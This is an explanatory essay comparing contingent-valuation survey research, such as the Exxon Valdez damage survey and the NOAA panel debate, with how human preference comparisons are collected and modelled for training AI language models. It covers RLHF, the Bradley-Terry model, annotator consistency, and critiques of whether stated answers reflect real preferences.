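# What research on stated preferences teaches about human feedback data for AI training

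## How valuation surveys and AI preference data are collected

Stated preference methods are surveys in which people say what they would choose or pay. Economists use them when there is no behaviour to observe. If a family drives to a lake to fish, an economist can estimate what the lake is worth to them from what they spend on the trip. But a family that will never visit Alaska might still be sorry to see its coast ruined, and nothing they buy would show that. Economists call what such people lose in an oil spill passive use value, and they can estimate it only with surveys.

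The oldest method of this kind is contingent valuation, which was proposed in 1947 and first applied in 1963, to outdoor recreation. Researchers describe a change, usually in a public good that has no market price, and ask people whether they would pay for it, or how much. Their willingness to pay is the most money they would give up to get the change. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2011 bibliography with more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries. In a choice experiment, a related method, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, often including a price.

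Developers of AI language models collect answers much like those in valuation surveys. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a volunteer user, reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. These judgments are called preference data. Developers use them to compare models and to train them, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for producing the kind of response that people preferred.

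Answers to valuation surveys are used in damage claims, and AI preference data is used to shape how a chatbot behaves. In both fields, researchers treat a stated choice as evidence of something they cannot observe directly, and they use the same mathematics to turn choices into numbers.

### One question about an oil spill

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The State of Alaska, preparing for a lawsuit, paid for a survey of what the damage was worth to American households, most of which would never see the place. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe how they ran it. Interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the country and completed interviews at 75% of the eligible ones. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes, nearly half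 of it spent on explanation.

The team's full report, *Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, contains the script. The interviewer first showed maps and photographs, said that 22,600 dead birds had been found, and assured the respondent that no species faced extinction. The interviewer then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound, keep it off the rocks, and surround any spilled oil with a floating fence. The respondent was told that scientists expected another spill as bad as the first within ten years without the escorts, and that the escorts would make such a spill almost impossible.

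The interviewer then explained that households would pay a single extra charge on their federal taxes, the oil companies would pay a special tax, and all the money would go into a Prince William Sound Protection Fund. Before asking for a decision, the interviewer read out some reasons people give for voting against, for instance that the ships would not protect any other coast, or that the money was more than they could afford. The team wanted respondents to find it easy to say "no" to a stranger in their living room.

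Respondents then heard officials' estimate of what the programme would cost their household and were asked whether, at that price, "would you vote for the program or against it?" The estimate was $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on which version of the questionnaire the household had been randomly assigned. A follow-up question gave a higher sum to people who had voted for the programme and a lower one to everyone else. For example, someone who accepted $30 was then asked about $60, and someone who refused it was asked about $10.

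Some surveys ask people for a figure instead of a vote. The OECD chapter illustrates the formats with a study of the landscape around Stonehenge. The open version asks for the maximum a person would pay each year in extra tax, and a payment card offers a list of sums to pick from. Carson and colleagues preferred the vote because, when a government can compel payment, answering a single take-it-or-leave-it question honestly is in a person's best interest. The follow-up question lacks that property, but they kept it because it makes the estimate much more precise, and accepted that it probably lowers the estimate.

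The share voting for the programme fell from 67% at a price of $10 to 34% at $120. Carson and colleagues counted "not sure" as "no", fitted a curve through the answers to both questions, and estimated median willingness to pay at $30 per household and the mean at $97. The mean is higher because a minority would pay a great deal. A method that assumes no particular curve puts the median between $30 and $60. The team multiplied the $30 by the number of English-speaking households in the country to get $2.8 billion, a deliberately low estimate.

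These numbers are used in damage claims, and governments also count them as benefits when they weigh a policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* lists surveys on cleaner air at the Grand Canyon and on the operation of the Glen Canyon dam, along with the Alaskan survey.

### One comparison of two responses

Suppose an annotator asks a chat assistant to explain a clause in a rental contract. Two replies appear side by side, one short and blunt, the other longer and more careful, with a warning to check local law. The annotator marks which is better and by how much, with no prices involved, and the conversation continues from the preferred reply.

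Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the screen that Anthropic used to collect preferences in 2022. Its eight-point scale ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. For training, the developers reduced each rating to which reply won. Other interfaces have five points with a tie in the middle, or a thumb up and a thumb down under a single reply. Lambert thinks the design of these screens is more art than science, because few people have studied how small changes in them affect the answers.

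Annotators don't see most of the work involved in collecting preference data. The developer and a data vendor agree on instructions, often in a long document that sets priorities and covers difficult cases. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the developer expects to discard much of the early batches. Developers also want the two replies that annotators compare to come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so old comparisons become much less useful. Each label records only which reply the annotator thought was better, and both may be wrong.

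Collections differ in who answers and in what counts as an answer. Anthropic used the eight-point screen to collect HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between replies (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors put a request to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) holds ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study with the same data, participants first filled in a survey on their values and on how an AI should behave, then scored replies in conversations that continued with whichever model scored highest at the start. All the models in PRISM had already been trained on human feedback, so participants never saw the wider range of behaviour that they might have liked or disliked. Participants in *PluriHarms* (2026),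 who were paid $15 an hour, rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, and the dataset contains no replies.

In the classic procedure, developers use the comparisons delivered by the vendor to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. They adjust the reward model until the preferred response in a comparison tends to score higher than the rejected one, and then train the chatbot to write responses with high scores. In direct preference training, they skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot so that it is more likely to produce the preferred responses and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

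### The mathematics they share

Economists explain a yes or no with the random utility model. Utility is their word for how well off an option leaves a person. In the model it has two parts, one that depends on things the analyst can measure and one that looks random from outside, because it reflects mood, attention, or circumstances that nobody recorded. People pick the option with the higher total. If the random parts follow a certain bell-like distribution (the extreme-value distribution), the probability of a yes has a simple form:

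P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × price)))

Here a is the utility the programme adds and b is the utility of a dollar. Half the people say yes when a − b × price is zero, so the median willingness to pay is a/b. If a = 2 and b = 0.1, for example, the median is 2/0.1 = $20. At a price of $10, the difference in utility is 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so about 73% say yes.

For comparisons of responses the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), on training self-driving cars from people's judgments of which of two driving sequences was more ethical, gives it in its standard form. With R for the reward model's score:

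P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The formula is the same, except that the gap between two reward scores replaces a − b × price. A gap of 1 again gives a probability of 73%.

| Price in the survey example | Difference in utility, or reward gap | Probability of a yes, or of A winning |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 88% |
| $10 | 1 | 73% |
| $20 | 0 | 50% |
| $30 | −1 | 27% |
| $40 | −2 | 12% |

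The fitting also works the same way. Because a, b and R can't be observed directly, an analyst looks for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. In machine learning, this means minimising a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to each answer. If the reward model gives A a 73% chance and the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. An economist who fits the yes-or-no formula minimises the same quantity. Other curves are possible, and Carson and colleagues used the Weibull. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known form of direct preference training, uses the same formula but computes the score from the chatbot. The score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the chatbot gives a response divided by the probability a frozen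 earlier copy gives it.

The scale of the results depends on the noise in people's choices. A reward gap of 1 means one unit relative to the random part, so if annotators became twice as erratic, the same difference in quality would appear as a gap of one half. Economists avoid this problem by dividing a by b, since the noise affects both equally and the ratio is in dollars. A reward model can't be corrected this way because it doesn't include a price.

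The other is that 73% can mean more than one thing. It could mean that 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that everyone leans towards A and picks it about three times in four. The formula fits both cases equally well, and a dataset in which each person judges each pair only once cannot distinguish them.

### Where human comparisons enter training in late 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers often need no reward model, because a program can check the answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as positive if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. For tasks without a single right answer, developers may write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader, usually another AI model, uses to score the work. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*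 (2026) calls training on these two kinds of reward a standard stage by now. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trains a set of specialist models, each with reward signals suited to its field, and then teaches a single model to imitate them.

Developers still use human preference data to train models for general conversation, but increasingly they use it to train an AI judge, which then scores the model's responses. NVIDIA, which publishes more about this than most companies, used such a judge for the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and calls it a generative reward model. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives both a helpfulness score and then ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the data for training such a judge as HelpSteer3, which is NVIDIA's own collection of human preferences,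 a subset of a release of 140,000 Arena votes, and some synthetic examples on safety. The engineers chose a judge over a plain Bradley-Terry reward model because several studies had found that judges handle unfamiliar responses better, which makes it harder for a chatbot to get high scores for bad responses.

The practice was still in use in October 2026. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained one model specifically for chat and agreement with human preferences, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The judge compared each response with a fixed one from another company's model, and the engineers averaged its scores across several rubrics instead of taking one overall score, as they had before. The categories therefore overlap. A judge learns from human choices and then grades by rubric, and rubrics can also be derived from human choices. In *Learning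 Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the researchers used people's preferences between long research reports to train a model that writes a new rubric for every question.

Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that make them, and that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The NVIDIA reports show that human comparisons still matter to at least one large developer. They also show why a flaw in those comparisons could spread widely, since all the judge's outputs depend on a single set of human choices.

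### How to tell whether the answers are any good

Economists have worried about the quality of such answers for much longer, and under legal scrutiny. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that the public could recover lost passive use value from a polluter. The Alaskan calculation covered some 90 million households, so each dollar of error in the median changed the damages by about $90 million. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, but the argument continued. The magazine Choices (1993), under a heading that referred to an attack on contingent valuation, reported that Exxon and the oil industry's trade association, the API, hired a consulting firm to work on the method after the settlement.

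Meanwhile the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for assessing damage from future spills, asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics whether to admit these surveys. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) took seriously the critics' concerns that people might not understand what they were valuing, might answer carelessly because their answers were not binding, or might be buying the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. The panel thought these problems were worse because passive use leaves no behaviour against which to check the answers. It still concluded that surveys which followed its strict guidelines could serve as "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment".

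Researchers in both fields needed terms for what could go wrong. In *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, Bishop and Boyle (2018) describe reliability as how tightly an archer's arrows cluster, and validity as whether they cluster around the bull's eye. In statistical terms, reliability concerns variance and validity concerns bias. A larger sample makes an average more precise, whatever causes the variance, but it does not reduce bias.

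A question is reliable to the degree that asking it again under the same conditions gets the same answer. Two years after the Alaskan survey, a different survey organisation gave the same questionnaire to a new national sample, and the estimates were almost identical. The equivalent test for preference data is to show annotators a pair they have already judged, without telling them it is a repeat, and count how often they change their choice.

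Validity is the degree to which an answer measures what researchers take it to measure. It is harder to assess because true willingness to pay is a state of mind, which researchers can't observe directly. Bishop and Boyle sort the indirect evidence about validity into three kinds.

*Content validity* concerns whether a study's procedures could capture the true value. In trial interviews for the Alaskan survey, some people assumed that the oil had killed kinds of sea mammal that it had not harmed. The team added those species to a card with a zero beside each, so that nobody would pay to save animals that were never in danger. The PRISM researchers similarly told the models to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings.

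*Construct validity* is about whether answers relate to other things as they should. As expected, people who doubted that the escort ships would work offered less for them, and richer people offered more. Researchers can also compare two measures of the same thing, which Bishop and Boyle call convergent validity. In the study of research reports, the report that scored higher on general rubrics, written by people to define a good report, was the one people preferred only slightly more often than chance. This mismatch indicates a problem, but, as is usual with convergent tests, we can't tell from it whether the rubrics or the choices are at fault.

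Testing *criterion validity* requires a measure that everyone already trusts. For valuation surveys, the preferred measure is actual payment. Arrow and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which people said what they would pay to join an environmental organisation, and some of them later got a real chance to join. They paid significantly less than they had said they would. For preference data, the measure can be a program that checks mathematics. Researchers can give annotators one correct and one incorrect solution and see which they choose. But a developer who has such a program can train on its results directly and has little need for annotators. People's judgments are most useful on matters like tone, tact and how much explanation is enough, where no trusted measure exists. The NOAA panel faced the same difficulty with passive use value.

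## The view that many answers are not preferences

Tests of reliability and validity depend on the assumption that people have a preference before they are asked about it. Some critics of valuation surveys doubted this, and in 2026 a group of AI researchers raised the same doubt about human feedback. These critics think an answer is weak evidence that the person had the kind of preference that economists' formulas require, especially if the question was unfamiliar or involved values. They don't think that everyone answers at random or that every answer is worthless.

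### What the valuation critics thought people were expressing

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, surveyed residents of greater Vancouver by telephone. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, gives the figures. One group valued extra rescue staff and equipment for disasters at an average of $123. Another group first valued a long list of environmental services, then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparation, and how much of that share should go to rescue. This second group valued rescue at an average of $14. They valued the whole list at $136, hardly more than the first group offered for rescue alone.

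Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" that later worried the NOAA panel. In their view, supporting rescue workers provides about as much satisfaction as supporting everything on the list, so people offer about the same amount for either. Bishop accepts that such inconsistencies occur but doubts this explanation, because the inconsistencies also appear with private goods and in experiments with real transactions, where moral satisfaction is an unlikely motive. He adds that if people do enjoy contributing, economists should count that enjoyment as a benefit.

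Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, offered a broader explanation. An attitude is a tendency to regard something with favour or disfavour, and at its core is a feeling that can be positive or negative, strong or weak. They split any answer into three parts:

X = A + S + e

Here A is the feeling about the thing itself, S is whatever is specific to the kind of question, and e is error. They argued that A accounts for most of the answer, whether the question asks for dollars, a rating or political support.

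Their evidence included a study of 37 public issues, in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum each used one of four scales. Some said what they would pay, while others rated the importance of the problem, their political support for a solution, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The researchers ranked the issues by their average score on each scale. The ranking by payment correlated with the other three at 0.76 to 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. The payment question seemed to measure much the same thing as the others.

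In economics, a preference is a position in a ranking of all the options, and it should not depend on how someone describes an option or which other options appear with it. Attitudes depend on both. In one experiment, people eligible for jury service set punitive damages for a business fraud, for a faulty safety cap that had left a child badly hurt, or for both. The median award was $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury among people who saw only one case, but $0.5 million and $2.5 million among people who saw both. People who saw the fraud alone compared it with other frauds, which made it look more serious than it did next to a child's injury.

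Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the trouble with contingent valuation was "not imprecise measurement but an incorrect theory". They compared searching for the economic value of the whooping crane to measuring the ether, the substance that physicists once wrongly believed carried light.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, came to a similar conclusion from tests of consistency. An adding-up test checks whether the amount people would pay for two goods together equals what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. They attributed the failures to "an absence of preferences", so they did not expect better surveys to help. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, was harsher, writing that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". He thought such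 studies should have no weight in public decisions until economists solved these problems.

Both men had an earlier connection with the Exxon case. They contributed to a 1993 volume of criticism, edited by Hausman, which Bishop notes grew out of work for the company. That is a reason to check which surveys they tested, but not enough reason to dismiss the Vancouver figures.

### No opinion, or one made on the spot

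If people had no preference beforehand, their answers must have come from somewhere. Political science and psychology offer different accounts of where.

Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions roughly every two years. On a typical question, 13 out of 20 people took the same side in successive rounds, when tossing coins would have produced 10. First-round answers predicted third-round answers as accurately as second-round answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the first-round answers should have been less accurate predictors because of the longer gap.

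Converse inferred that some people had a firm opinion and kept it, while the rest had none and answered at random. Researchers now call these random answers non-attitudes. This model fit the answers to one question almost perfectly, which was about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity. It fit the other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a few people had really changed their minds on those.

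He also considered whether the questions were badly written. To check, he looked at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews, and found that their answers to the standard question on it were much more stable. The same question could therefore be reliable for people who cared about the subject and useless for others.

In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argued that people often build a preference while answering a question about it. One of his examples is an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and one with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, each with some chance of a loss. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other one.

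Slovic explains the reversals by arguing that a question about price draws attention to amounts of money, so the big prize counts for more than it does in a choice. If so, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. In a later experiment with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists tried to eliminate the effect by raising the stakes, but failed. It disappeared only in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

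The non-attitude theory predicts that a person with no opinion will give unrelated answers when asked the same question again. Under the constructed-preference theory, a person may give the same answer every time under the same conditions, but change it in a predictable direction when the wording, order or scale changes. Repeating a question can therefore reveal a non-attitude but miss a constructed preference.

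Random answers and answers swayed by the layout would also harm training in different ways. If 30 annotators out of 100 firmly prefer reply A and the other 70 choose at random, A gets about 65 votes. It still wins, but with a smaller share of the vote than it would get from only the annotators who have a preference. But if the layout makes everyone notice length, most votes may go to the longer reply, and collecting more votes will only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

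### The same argument about AI feedback

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both theories to preference data. They find three assumptions in ordinary practice: that each annotator has a preference about a response, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Researchers who want AI systems to reflect a range of values have already questioned the third. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check the first two before deciding how to combine labels.

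Suppose ten annotators split evenly over whether a chatbot's reply to a political question is fair. The same votes could come from two groups with different values or from ten people who have no view and answer at random. In the first case, a developer could reasonably train a separate reward model for each group, but in the second, those models would be trained on random answers.

The paper's abstract states that annotations often fail to reflect genuine preferences. The main text adds the qualification that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The paper focuses on judgments of matters such as political neutrality, harm and emotional support. It sorts answers into four types, each with its own treatment.

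| Type of answer | Where it comes from | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The task fails to capture the annotator's view, for example because of confusion | Fix the instrument or screen annotators |
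| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it, and represent disagreements |

A genuine preference should last over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does and fit with related attitudes. In practice, non-attitudes and constructed preferences are the hardest to tell apart, because both can produce inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by looking at the text being rated. When an annotator gave very different scores to the same routine greeting, they called this a non-attitude, since a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They called it a constructed preference when scores varied for a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model, because a reader could see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

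The result depends on what the researcher thinks is worth having a preference about. Someone might enjoy a cheerful greeting in one conversation and find it irritating in another. How the researcher labels such answers matters, because a developer would discard answers that aren't preferences but might keep preferences that vary with context. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers takes judgment, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting them this way produces a better reward model.

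### Annotators who read "helpful" differently

Some annotators are consistent but answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, which means that the same question measures different things in different people.

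Two annotators comparing the two replies about a rental contract may interpret "helpful" differently. One reads it as "informative" and picks the longer reply. The other wants to know what to do next and picks the shorter one. Both make the same choice a month later, even with the replies in the opposite order or the request slightly reworded. They pass every consistency check, because these checks compare each person's answers only with their own earlier answers. The developer sees two reliable annotators who disagree and may conclude that they have different values.

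Researchers need other methods to find the problem. They can interview annotators about what they took the word to mean. They can also check for differential item functioning, where people from different groups answer a particular question differently even though their judgments otherwise match. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions.

But how people interpret a word can also depend on their values. A person may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support in a helper, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that people weigh the parts of helpfulness according to their values. One way to tell whether annotators differ in interpretation or in what they want is to define the word and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, they had probably been reading the instruction differently. If they apply the definition but still say they would rather have the other reply, they differ in what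 they want.

### Whether instability means that a preference is missing

An annotator who gives different answers to the same question may have a weak preference, which the random utility model allows for. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such answers can be defensible. They object that the model doesn't distinguish this person from people with no preference, or from people whose choices follow the wording or the order of the replies.

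Converse's figures show how hard it is to separate random answers from leanings that people follow inconsistently. If the public is evenly split on a two-sided question, and 30% have firm opinions while 70% answer by coin toss, then 65% will give the same answer twice (the 30%, plus half of the 70%). This matches Converse's 13 out of 20. If everyone instead has a leaning and follows it 77.4% of the time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.774² + 0.226², which is also 65%.

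| Times asked | Same answer every time, if 30% are firm and 70% toss coins | Same answer every time, if everyone follows a leaning 77.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| 6 | 32.2% | 21.5% |

Converse had three rounds of answers, and in this simple case three are not enough. Preference datasets rarely have more than one.

Carelessness could also cause inconsistent answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all of it, though an attentive person can still have a weak preference.

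The attitude argument is also somewhat weaker for chatbots than for damage claims. A court needs a sum of money, and Kahneman and colleagues found little reason to trust the absolute amounts people name. A developer mainly needs to know which reply people like better, and attitudes are fairly good for ranking things. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that asking people to choose may be better than asking about issues one at a time. They also expected ratings and choices to agree when two things bring the same comparisons to mind, as two replies to the same request usually will.

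But their rankings averaged the answers of 50 to 115 people per version of each issue, while a developer may have only one judgment of each pair. What the attitude is about also matters. If annotators like a reply because it sounds warm, their choice is good evidence about its tone but poor evidence about whether its advice is correct.

### What would count against the view

Kahneman and colleagues wrote that it would be "a major surprise" if stated payments reliably passed the adding-up test. Diamond and Hausman's case rests on the same test, so a series of well-designed surveys that passed it would undermine both arguments.

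Researchers could test this view on AI feedback by showing annotators the same value-laden comparisons several weeks apart, with the replies in a different order and the instructions reworded. If their choices were about as stable as when one reply is plainly better, it would be hard to maintain that people tend to lack preferences on questions about values. The view would also be weaker if those choices predicted what people did later, such as which of two assistants they kept using. And if most of the inconsistency went away when annotators had more time, haste would explain it better than a lack of preferences.

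Consistent answers alone don't prove that annotators have a preference, because a critic can always attribute the consistency to a steady misreading or an unchanging layout. Training annotators to be consistent doesn't solve this, since the training might create the preference. Researchers could test for this by training separate groups with different layouts and then giving them all the same one. If the groups made the same choices, the preference probably existed before the training. If each group still favoured whatever its own layout had emphasised, that would support Slovic.

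## The view that good design and modelling make the answers usable

Defenders of valuation surveys accept most of the odd results that critics report, but attribute them to how the questions were written. They argue that strange answers to a vague question are weak evidence of how people would answer a clear one. Even clear questions get some inconsistent answers, so economists and AI researchers also use statistical models to estimate what people prefer. These models still depend on good design, because they can correct only for influences that the designers varied or recorded.

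### Replies to the valuation critics

Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, defended the method in the same journal issue where Diamond and Hausman attacked it. He described how researchers had made surveys more reliable, for instance by asking people to vote on a tax, and answered the charge that the results contradict economic theory. Carson (2012) also replied to critics, in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available*, the same year Hausman renewed his criticism. Hanemann and Carson had both worked on the Alaskan survey, and Carson discloses 30 years of valuation studies for government agencies, so the defenders had interests at stake too.

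Carson agrees that economists should be sceptical of surveys and that many surveys are inadequate. In an earlier paper, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, he wrote that both sides know people sometimes offer to pay no more for a larger good than for a smaller one, and disagree only about whether good design, testing and interviewing can generally prevent this.

Carson's best-known example is a survey in a shopping mall about birds dying in oil-filled ponds. People offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, which critics took as proof that the answers had little to do with birds. But the questionnaire also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have treated these as much the same loss. Hanemann later repeated the survey in a mall with shares of 1% and 10%, and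 people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

Arrow and colleagues wrote the NOAA report before this repeat. They knew the argument about percentages but still thought the original result raised serious questions about whether the answers were rational. The repeat shows that people respond to a difference they can see, which strengthens Carson's case. It doesn't show that the extra amount they offered was right, or that they would respond to a change in the number of birds if the percentage stayed the same.

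Carson explains some other anomalies without blaming the questionnaire. A household that has paid for one programme has less money left, and may have less need of a similar one, so economic theory predicts that people will value a programme less when it comes later in a list. This could account for part of the drop from $123 to $14 in the Vancouver study, but the effect would have to be very strong to account for all of it. The adding-up test also has a practical problem, because respondents must imagine that they have received and paid for one good before they value the next.

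People also fail the adding-up test with ordinary purchases. Carson cites an experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which students failed it with coffee and pizza. Nobody concludes from this that students have no preferences about pizza, so the same failure in a survey can't prove that people have none about Alaska. Kahneman and his colleagues could accept this and reply that the economic theory of preference also describes ordinary purchases badly. The pizza result helps persuade a court or government that already trusts market prices, but gives less reassurance to anyone who doubts that choices reveal settled preferences at all.

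Carson also makes the practical argument that if a government refuses to use surveys, passive use value usually enters its calculations as zero, which he thinks is almost never right. Hausman prefers no number to a survey number and, as the OECD chapter reports, would rather rely on experts. Similarly, an AI developer who throws out human comparisons still has to train the chatbot towards some idea of a good reply, and will get that idea from someone else, such as whoever writes a rubric. This is a reason to improve the comparisons, but it doesn't make them accurate.

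### Rules for a usable survey

The NOAA panel accepted the argument about design on the condition that designers prove their survey works. Its members knew how easily wording changes answers about attitudes. Fewer people agree to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it, though the two mean the same thing. But voters in real referendums are subject to most of the same effects, and society still takes the result as evidence of what they want. The panel therefore advised researchers to make the survey as much like a referendum as possible. Each of the panel's main recommendations is meant to address a particular worry.

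| Recommendation | Worry it answers |
|---|---|
| Interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and keep refusals low | People who care most about the issue are the likeliest to take part |
| Ask for a vote at a stated price | People rarely put a price on a public good, and naming a huge sum costs them nothing |
| Remind people of similar places that are undamaged and of other uses for their money | People may value the programme as if it were the only good cause |
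| Allow "no answer", and ask everyone the reason for their vote | Some people have no view, and others are voting against the oil industry |
| Test the wording, the photographs and the effect of the interviewer | Any of these can push the answers in one direction |
| When in doubt, choose the design that gives a lower estimate | People tend to say they would pay more than they really would |

The panel did not require researchers to follow every rule, but it thought a single serious departure could make a survey suspect. It also said even the best surveys of the time had not dealt convincingly with some problems, including the warm glow of giving and a dislike of big business.

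The panel's main proposal for research was for the government to establish the damage from a few reference spills, by any method it liked. Researchers could then ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of these. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. In effect, the panel proposed replacing some questions about money with comparisons, the kind of judgment annotators already make.

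Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) revised the rules in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* after two more decades of research. Researchers had never widely adopted face-to-face interviews. The panel had also written before internet surveys existed and had not considered choice experiments. Johnston and colleagues kept the referendum format and put more emphasis on incentives. They wanted questions that give respondents a reason to answer truthfully, and complained that official guidance still allowed open-ended questions, which don't.

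They also wanted evidence that respondents understood and believed the description of what would change and how. Researchers should avoid words like "high" and "low" unless they define them. They should normally hold at least four to six focus groups before the survey, with more for unfamiliar goods, and record what they learned and changed.

Johnston and colleagues add that an estimate can be valid even if it changes with the information or framing, because behaviour in markets changes with these too. This only partly answers Slovic, because learning a new fact about a product is a good reason to change one's mind, but seeing the same facts in a different order usually isn't, even if shoppers are just as easily swayed by it.

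### Annotators as survey respondents

In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue for applying such methods to AI. They recognise that annotating data differs from answering a survey. Survey respondents answer varied questions, mostly about themselves, while annotators repeatedly make much the same judgment about something else. The answers also serve different purposes, since pollsters want to know what share of the public holds a view and developers want patterns that will predict judgments of new material. Both still need answers that capture what each person thinks, from a group that represents the relevant population.

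People who hold this view explain how answers go wrong with a standard four-step account of how people answer questions. A person understands the question, recalls relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the options on offer. An annotator comparing two explanations of a rental contract could fail at any step. They may misunderstand "better", know nothing about tenancy law, decide before weighing both explanations, or find that no button matches their view. Each failure needs a different fix, such as a definition of "better", an annotator who knows the law, more time, or a button for a tie.

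Eckman and colleagues draw much of their evidence from surveys and present many of their claims about annotation as hypotheses. They also have some direct evidence. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), for example, Kern and colleagues changed the layout of a labelling task and found that both the labels and the models trained on them changed. In 2025 slides, Eckman reduced the practical advice to a short list that includes adequate pay, simple instructions and testing.

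Better questions can't fix a bias in who answers them. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be more willing than most to label photographs of possible parking violations, and more inclined to see a violation. If many annotators are like this, the model will learn to label photographs as violations when most people would not.

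Pollsters correct for such imbalances by weighting. Suppose 80% of a developer's annotators are under 40, and 60% of those under 40 prefer a chatty reply, compared with 20% of the older annotators. The chatty reply wins 52% of the votes. If half the chatbot's users are 40 or older, the developer should give the two groups equal weight, and the chatty reply's share falls to 40%.

Weighting works only if developers record the characteristics that matter, and some crowdworkers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy. Developers also need to know which population they are trying to match. The Alaskan survey was meant to represent American households. Eckman and colleagues leave open whether an AI developer should aim to represent the people who use a model or everyone it affects, and the choice could change which reply is preferred overall.

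### How models use inconsistency

In a random utility model, the inconsistency in annotators' choices helps measure how much they prefer one reply to another, though a critic may see it as a sign of unstable preferences. If an annotator picks reply A over reply B 75% of the time, the gap in utility between the replies is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. At 95%, the gap is about 2.9. If annotators always agreed with one another and with themselves, their choices would show the order of the replies but not the distances between them.

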